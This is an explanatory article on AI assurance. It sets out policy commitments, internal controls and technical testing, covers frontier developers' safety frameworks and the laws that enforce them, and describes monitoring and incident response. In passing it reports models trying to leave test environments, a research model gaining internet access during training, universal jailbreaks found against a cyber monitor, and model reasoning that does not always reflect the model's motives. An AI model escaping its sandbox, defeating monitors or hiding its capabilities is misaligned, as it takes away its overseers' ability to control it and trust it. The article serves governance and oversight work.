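# Policy, internal controls and technical testing in AI assurance

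## What AI assurance is

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system and the organisation behind it meet stated requirements. A hospital buying a diagnostic model, a regulator deciding whether to permit it and, to some extent, even the directors of the company that built it must rely on a system they cannot inspect for themselves. Assurance gives them a basis for judging the model other than the word of the team that built it.

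Published definitions of assurance differ mainly in what the evidence is about. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system performs; evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against the benchmarks in a standard; and communicating means getting the result to the people who need it, in a report, a dashboard or perhaps eventually a certificate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) starts from the professional standards of internal auditors and defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes are effective. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International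 Security and Cooperation, extends the term to products, services, organisations and individual professionals.

The broad definition of AI assurance covers both the AI system and the organisation that develops it, because the two are hard to separate. A model that is harmless with working protections can be dangerous without them, and whether the protections work depends partly on what the developer's staff do.

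Someone also has to state the requirement before anyone can gather evidence for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, uses the term "assurance claim" for a statement in which the relevant people need sufficient confidence. Its most general claim is that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The evidence therefore has to cover both that scope and the system's whole life. Tests in English may not support a claim about use in other languages, and results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

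### Assurance, safety and audit

A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm in the setting where it is used. Assurance is the grounds for believing that it is safe. A model with modest capabilities may be safe even though nobody has tested it, and an extensively tested model may be unsafe because the testers examined the wrong things. Gathering evidence does not itself make a system safer, though poor test results often lead to fixes.

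Assurance comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assurance level" to mean how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant. This depends partly on the audit's scope and methods and on how much the auditors could see, so two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion about the same model and deserve different amounts of trust.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. They treat audits as one kind of assessment. An assessment may involve verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power a training run used), or evaluation, which means measuring or analysing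 the properties of a system or organisation. The UK government likewise lists bias audits and compliance audits among several techniques, alongside risk assessments, impact assessments and formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a specification.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw a sharper line between auditing and assurance, borrowed from business accounting. In their account, auditors look for faults and breaches of rules in what a system produces, mostly after its release. Assurance, of which they consider auditing a major element, also examines the process that led to those results, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working with its builders to improve it. They therefore propose a procedure in which an assessor interviews everyone with a stake in the system,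 from executives to the people it affects, scores both the process and the results against a rubric of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations.

Usage is not settled, however. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that reach deep into a company's decision-making and continue through development, and Kim and colleagues would probably call much of that work assurance. A more practical distinction is who does the examining. Engineers who test their own model before a release produce assurance evidence, but they are not auditing, because they are not independent of the work. Internal audit is a function inside the organisation that is independent of the teams it examines and reports to the board. In an external audit, an outside body examines the organisation's claims, controls or systems.

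### Three layers and one example

The evidence comes from three layers. *Policy* is an organisation's written commitments about risk: what it will measure, require, refuse and disclose. An *internal control* is an organisation's procedure or mechanism for preventing, detecting or correcting departures from its policy. *Technical testing* measures what a model or its protections do, through evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or log analysis. Together, the three layers address what the organisation has promised, whether it is doing what it promised, and whether what it does works.

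A company whose chatbot can discuss biology at the level of a graduate student might promise that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. This promise is an example of policy. The largest developers put such promises in a safety framework, a published policy for severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The promise often comes with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the policy requires stronger protections or a halt. The chatbot company might set its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantially more help than a search engine would.

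The company installs a filter to keep its promise. The filter is a smaller program that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones before the chatbot answers. It is a safeguard, a measure that reduces harm from a model. Running the filter on live traffic is an internal control. The arrangements around it are also internal controls: an alarm that sounds if the filter stops, a rule about who may switch it off, and a release review, a decision point that a model must pass before wider use. At the review, a named manager must confirm that the filter is in place.

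Finally, the company tests the filter. Its testers write several hundred requests. Some are plainly dangerous, some hide the danger inside a short story or split it into innocent-looking pieces, and some are ordinary questions that a biology student might ask. The testers count the dangerous requests that get through and the ordinary ones that the filter blocks.

If the company had no policy, the testers could still know that the filter blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests in their set. But nobody could tell whether 95 is enough, because the company would never have stated how much risk it would accept. Nobody could tell whether the filter should cover toxins as well as viruses, or the company's staff as well as its customers. Management could also switch the filter off without breaking any commitment.

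If the internal controls are missing, the company has a promise and an impressive test result, which may have been obtained on a copy of the filter in a laboratory. No one knows whether customers' requests pass through that filter, because an engineer may have disabled it during an outage and forgotten to turn it back on. *The Full Inventory*, an article by Resaro, a company that sells AI assurance, likewise argues that a polished policy manual is worth very little to an assessor without evidence that it is used.

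Auditors distinguish a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if staff carried it out as written, from its operating effectiveness, which is whether staff do carry it out. For example, a rule that a manager must confirm the filter before release may be well designed but fail in operation because the manager signs without looking.

Coverage is the share of relevant models, users and traffic to which a control or test applies. Suppose a filter blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it reads, but reads only 80 per cent of traffic because one older product never received it. If dangerous requests make up the same share of traffic in every product, the filter blocks 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent, of them. If the people sending them discover the older product and move to it, that figure falls towards zero, while the filter's test result remains 95 per cent.

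If the company instead has no testing, it can produce its promise and a year of logs showing that the filter ran on every request, but it does not know whether the filter stops anything that matters. The filter might, for example, miss every request in Portuguese. Gomez and colleagues make the more general point that an audit of the systems around a model can establish whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

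Even when all three layers are present, they can fail together through a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. For example, one biologist might draw up the policy's list of dangerous topics, and the engineers might use the same list to train the filter and write the test. If the biologist left out a family of pathogens, the policy would not cover it, the filter would let it through, the testers would never try it, and the records would show no problem.

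Someone then has to decide whether the promise, the control records and the test results together justify a release. One way to set out that reasoning is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where the layers come from

According to the UK government, the word "assurance" came from accountancy and was later adapted to cyber security and quality management. Much of the vocabulary of the first two layers comes from financial control. A company writes down who may approve payments and requires a second signature above a certain sum. Auditors then check a sample of payments for both signatures, which is the simplest form of a check of operating effectiveness. Gomez and colleagues note that internal audit as a discipline goes back to the 1930s. Quality management added the practice of certifying an organisation's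 whole way of working, which ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, continues.

Safety engineering developed around systems that could kill people when they failed, such as aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Its practitioners start from the harm and work back to the failures that could cause it. They add several protections, then check whether a single event, such as a fire or a loss of power, could disable all of them. The safety case and the idea of common-cause failure come from safety engineering.

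The third layer draws most heavily on software testing, where a tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with what it should have been. An ordinary program usually passes or fails such a test, but a language model can answer the same request differently on two attempts, and nobody can list all the requests it will receive. Testers therefore report rates and have to say how uncertain those rates are. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for both rigorous software testing and performance assessment with measures of uncertainty.

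### How published schemes divide the subject

NIST itself does not use the three layers. Its framework has four functions:

- *Govern* covers policies, roles, accountability and the culture of an organisation.
- *Map* establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong, and leads to a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- *Measure* covers testing and monitoring.
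- *Manage*, in the summary in arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, means setting priorities among the risks, responding to them and recovering from them.

In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the Govern function applies to all of an organisation's AI risk management, while the organisation can apply the other three functions (Map, Measure and Manage) to a particular system.

Gomez and colleagues divide internal auditors' work by level instead. At the governance level, auditors examine who makes decisions and who oversees them. At the system level, they examine the technical and organisational measures around a model, such as access controls and incident response. At the model level, they examine the model's behaviour and capabilities. The table maps both schemes to the three layers.

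| Layer | Functions in the NIST framework | Levels in Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: what has the organisation promised? | Govern (policies, risk tolerance); map (intended use, relevant risks) | Governance (safety commitments, decision rights) |
| Internal controls: is it doing it? | Govern (system inventory, incident plans); map (first go/no-go decision); manage (response and recovery) | Governance (release reviews, escalation); system (access controls, logging, incident response) |
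| Technical testing: does it work? | Measure (tests before release, monitoring in use, checks on existing controls) | System (trials of monitoring and response in live operation); model (dangerous capabilities, reliability of filters) |

The fit is loose because NIST sorts by activity, Gomez and colleagues sort by the object under examination, and the three layers separate kinds of evidence. The overlap is clearest in NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the online companion to the framework, which recommends policies on incident response and on keeping an inventory of AI systems. These are policy while they exist only on paper and become internal controls once somebody maintains the inventory and rehearses the response. The imaginary company's filter also falls into more than one category, since Gomez and colleagues would examine its error rate at the model level, the logging around it at the system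 level and the manager's sign-off at the governance level.

NIST is also revising its scheme. The White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence. The diagram accompanying the announcement shows the same four functions.

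Other frameworks treat the use of a system as a separate category. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes governance, model and application audits, and Resaro separates the management system, the technical stack and the real-world impact. Under the three layers, evidence from use falls under either technical testing or internal controls. Checking logs to find out how often the filter failed last month is technical testing, while the procedure for getting a customer's complaint to someone who can fix the filter is an internal control.

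## Policy commitments

The imaginary chatbot company made its promise in one sentence. The largest developers need about twenty pages, because a promise that other people can check must specify which harm the company is worried about, how capable a model must be before the rule applies, which safeguards the company then needs, who decides whether they are good enough, when the company may make an exception, who can change the rule, and what outsiders get to see.

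### Anthropic's framework, clause by clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth version since September 2023. It covers catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with lesser harms in other documents, such as its usage policy.

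The policy has four thresholds:

- *Known weapons.* A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- *Novel weapons.* A model could take the place of the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind.
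- *Sabotage.* An organisation relies so heavily on AI systems, and gives them so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- *Automated research.* Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that AI itself has plausibly caused.

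Only the threshold for automated research is quantified in much detail. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The other thresholds depend more on how people interpret words such as "significantly" and "plausible".

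Anthropic lists the matching safeguards in two columns, one for its own plans and one for its industry-wide recommendations. Its own plan for known weapons is fairly concrete. The company will keep its filters at least as robust as the first generation, control who gets exemptions, pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. For sabotage, it mainly plans to describe its models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in its published reports. Under the stricter industry column, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but states that it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally.

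Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that some measures the policy now recommends for the whole industry used to be unilateral commitments. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but in announcing the rewrite Anthropic also credited the old policy, which did not depend on what other developers did, with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The company has kept its commitment to those protections.

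The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The two also propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Trust, and the officer interprets the policy. Much of the interpretation is therefore done by people who are also responsible for the company's plans.

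If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it, which makes this exception harder to use than the ordinary route. Anthropic may also depart from the safeguards it has described, as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy departures, generally in its next report. It promises to delay development in only two situations, though it may pause at other times: when it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and when all its competitors at that level can show strong protections that it has not yet matched.

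Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. It must disclose the existence of every redaction and give at least 200 employees the full text. It must also publish each amendment to the policy, but may do so on the day the amendment takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similar parts. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical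 one needs them during development too. A Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, includes a level for harmful manipulation, which is not among Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds. When a model reaches one of the levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model and, for some research capabilities, before large-scale internal use. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments. Because of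 that wording, an outsider could hardly call a failure to share information a breach of the framework.

### A standard for controls and tests

Without a policy, nobody could say whether the chatbot company's filter was good enough. In its policy, Anthropic promises that if it replaces its own filter, the new one will be at least as robust, so a replacement that let through more attacks than the original on the same test would fail. An auditor could likewise count the employees who received the full Risk Report and find 150 instead of the promised 200.

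Where a policy is vaguer, even dramatic results remain open to argument. Before releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI tested a monitor meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a set of dangerous requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found another in about ten hours. OpenAI said it would fix the six complete jailbreaks, but decided they were no reason to hold back the model because the model had other safeguards.

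That may have been the right decision. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) restates. The policy sets no maximum number of jailbreaks or minimum number of hours of work, so critics can disagree with the company's judgement but would struggle to show that it broke its policy.

Putting a number in a commitment does not always improve it, because a precise promise is useful only if somebody can measure whether the company has kept it. Anthropic once required a safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the next threshold, expressed as a sixfold increase in training scale, but later dropped it because its tests could not establish such a margin with confidence.

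### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made safety frameworks enforceable in roughly the same way, by letting developers write most of their own frameworks and then requiring them to follow what they wrote. California did this through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York through the RAISE Act. The EU's approach is less direct. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

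| Law | Status | What the developer must publish and follow | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Its safety framework, plus a report with each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Its safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
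| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Commission can enforce from August 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed to manage the risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of a single incident, which Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, summarizes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance, so a company risks breaking the law if it advertises its framework while ignoring it. But the law does not set an acceptable level of risk, and companies have some incentive to promise less because a broken promise can lead to a fine.

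The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum for one violation in California is $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU maximum is $300 million. Fines for several violations could add up in California, but a single breach there probably threatens a large company's reputation more than its finances.

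Developers have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the EU code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Separate documents make sense because the laws define their terms differently from the companies. However, a reader who finds a breach of the better-known policy must also check whether the legally binding document contains the same promise.

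The legal document can also be broader than the voluntary one. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its voluntary framework in 2025, but its governance framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory to the EU code must assess. The governance framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

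### When the wording gives way

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch under its framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework requires at the High level. These safeguards are meant to protect against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident of its compliance.

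In its defence, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant that the safeguards were necessary when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said that the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

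In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions after the fact, would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that the stricter reading would require. OpenAI had therefore probably not met its own requirement under the stricter reading, while the looser reading made the requirement depend on an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. This does not prove that OpenAI violated SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February 2026 that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

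OpenAI at least published its interpretation of the policy with the model. But a company that first explains its rule when it has to apply it is, in effect, judging its own compliance. Naming an independent person to interpret the policy, and publishing the interpretation before a release decision, would remove much of the suspicion this creates.

### Thresholds that move

A company can also change its policy openly. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. For a model to reach the new threshold, a well-resourced team, with millions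 of dollars and support from recent PhDs, would have to be able to use it throughout design and deployment instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it revised the threshold to more closely track the danger it was concerned about. It describes the change as a clarification of what it had always meant in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released under the new wording. The company adds that its arguments that earlier models did not cross the old threshold would also show that they do not cross the new one.

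"Clarification" seems too mild a word for this change. A model that could not replace a leading virologist but could cut a competent team's work from three years to one would surely provide significant help, yet it might fall short of functional substitution. The new threshold also includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one required damage far beyond that. The change lowers the bar for harm but raises it for capability, which is what Anthropic's tests mostly concern.

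Anthropic's argument about earlier models does not show that the threshold's meaning stayed the same either. Any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one, so Anthropic would also need to argue that any model over the old threshold would be over the new one.

The change in wording could affect which models cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the old wording, rated the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Three months later, in the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic was still uncertain how much AI might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. Such a speed-up fits "significantly help" more naturally than "functionally substitute". Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not cross the threshold under either wording, mainly because it was less capable than an earlier model,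 Claude Mythos Preview, which had not crossed it. The change therefore probably did not affect that release, but it could affect a later, stronger model, since crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to extend its protections to more uses.

Developers have also made other changes close to the time a rule would apply. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stronger security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it activated that standard for a new model. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model would not add much to it. OpenAI had changed its rules a month earlier. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium risk", but the new framework allowed it to release a model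 rated High with sufficient safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules may differ less than they appear to.

A company that revises a threshold as its models approach it may be acting in good faith, since companies learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it, and some of the old definitions were poor. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold because readers had asked whether it would be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by the same amount. Anthropic answered that it would not, and admitted that the idea behind the threshold had been difficult to turn into a workable test.

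A revision can also make a policy stricter. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra had come near the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company was adding monitoring that required about 20 per cent extra computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. To show that it had not revised a policy for convenience, a developer could assess its next model under both the old and the new wording and publish both results.

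### What happens after a breach

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it found that it had fallen short in four ways. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced a specified test of autonomy without amending the policy. It had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

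The lapses were minor, and few companies would have volunteered them. The remedies are more revealing, because in three of the four cases Anthropic changed the policy, for instance by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible, and it promised to track its compliance better. But nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether the rule or the behaviour should change.

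Version 3.4 has more procedures for handling a breach. Staff can report a breach anonymously, the company must investigate, and the board receives an update every quarter. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but it "may" tell the public. The policy sets no fixed penalties. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate plan for improving its protections, are explicitly not hard commitments, although the company promises to grade its own progress in public.

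In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, using a detailed rubric and the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public has no evidence that a company kept its commitment, though the company might still guard its weights well and say almost nothing about how.

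*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, assessed what companies had committed to do, not whether they did it. It scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only about 52 per cent. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or named a specific capability at which it would pause development. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the frameworks have changed since.

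## Internal controls

Researchers who score safety frameworks are assessing what companies promise to do. To keep those promises, a company needs internal controls that people or software carry out every day, even when a release is running late. Auditors usually sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops a departure from policy before it happens, a detective control finds one that has happened or is under way, and a corrective control limits the damage and addresses the cause.

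### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Limits on access are the most familiar preventive controls. An engineer without access to a model's weights cannot leak them by accident, and a thief who steals that engineer's password cannot use it to reach them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026. Anthropic cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Standing access stays open even when nobody needs it. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

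Monitoring and logging are detective controls. At the largest developers, AI systems do much of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to increasingly sophisticated automated investigators. The investigators check the full sequence of actions, and any reasoning the model has written out, for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The written reasoning is useful, but in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledges that it does not always give an accurate picture of a model's motives.

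Incident response is mostly corrective. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. To check whether these changes helped, it replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new protections in place. The protections caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access only after this check.

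One mechanism can do several of these jobs. After its models reached real computer systems during outside tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to get out of a test environment or unexpectedly has internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

How much a company should spend on each type of control depends largely on whether it can undo the harm. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, so prevention matters most there. For a chatbot that gives bad refund advice, quick detection and an apology may be enough. But prevention only works against problems somebody has anticipated, and OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways nobody had written a test for.

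### The life of one control

Internal controls are designed around specific risks. One risk for OpenAI in August 2026 was that a model in training would reach a network or system it was supposed to stay out of. Under the company's rule for this risk, if monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

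The rule then needs one named owner with the authority to stop the job. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together, which brings in the right expertise, but each team can assume that another is dealing with the alert.

The mechanism consists of the monitor, the pager and some means of stopping the job. It should leave a record of when the alert went out, when somebody first looked at it, what that person decided and why, and when the job stopped. Somebody outside the three teams should check the record by taking a sample of serious alerts and working out how long each one took. The checker should also read the reasons given for dismissing alerts, because a team could meet the 30-minute limit every time by calling every alert a false alarm.

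The control was tested in practice on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on OpenAI's own account, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for two and a half hours. Unless they had confirmed in the meantime that the alert was a false alarm, they exceeded the August limit by about two hours. Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) also describes an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

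OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

### Design, operation and coverage

The September delay could have been a failure of design or of operation. If staff had a quick way to stop the job but hesitated, they failed to carry out a well-designed control. If they had no quick way to stop it, the 30-minute rule was unrealistic. Retraining staff would fix only a failure of operation. OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop jobs, which suggests that it saw the design as at least part of the problem.

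Auditors can assess a control's design by following a single case through it from beginning to end and asking at each step what would happen if somebody were absent or a system were down. Operating effectiveness takes longer to establish, because the auditor needs examples from a period of normal work. Suppose managers skip the required check in 5 per cent of release reviews. An auditor who examines 25 randomly chosen reviews has a 28 per cent chance of finding no skipped checks (0.95 to the power of 25). To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the auditor would need 59 reviews, and few companies hold that many major release reviews in a year. When decisions are rare, it is therefore better to examine all of them.

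Software usually does the same thing each time until somebody changes it, so an auditor may learn more about an automated control from one careful test and a reliable record of code changes than from a large sample.

Neither kind of check establishes coverage unless the auditor deliberately looks for it. Suppose the imaginary chatbot company answers a million requests a day through four channels:

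| Channel | Requests a day | Requests the filter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Phone app | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Connection for business software | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Overnight service for bulk jobs | 50,000 | 0 |

Engineers built the overnight service in a hurry for one large customer and never connected it to the filter. The testing team sends 400 dangerous requests to the filter, which blocks 380, or 95 per cent. Worried that the set is too small, the team doubles it and again gets 95 per cent. It then hires outside experts to write harder requests, and the engineers improve the filter until it blocks 99 per cent.

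None of this work can reveal the gap, because the testers send their requests straight to the filter. The filter does not check any requests in the overnight channel, so the company blocks none of the dangerous ones there, however good the filter is.

The filter's own log does not reveal the gap either, because requests that never reached the filter left no entry. The log's 950,000 daily entries are all in order, so an auditor could sample them for a year without finding a fault. To find the gap, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the billing system, which shows a million answers a day. The other 50,000 come from the overnight service. The auditor could also send a harmless, marked request through every channel and look for it in the filter's log, but this works only for channels that somebody remembers.

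Gaps in monitoring coverage often result from reasonable decisions about priorities. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic had monitored its internal coding agents, but wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside organisations ran. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies have since extended their monitoring. A coverage figure also depends on which runs the company counts. A developer that monitors all its "high-risk" runs can truthfully report 100 per cent coverage, even if it has misclassified some risky runs as low-risk.

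### OpenAI's staged controls

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's controls by stage of a model's life. Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
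| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

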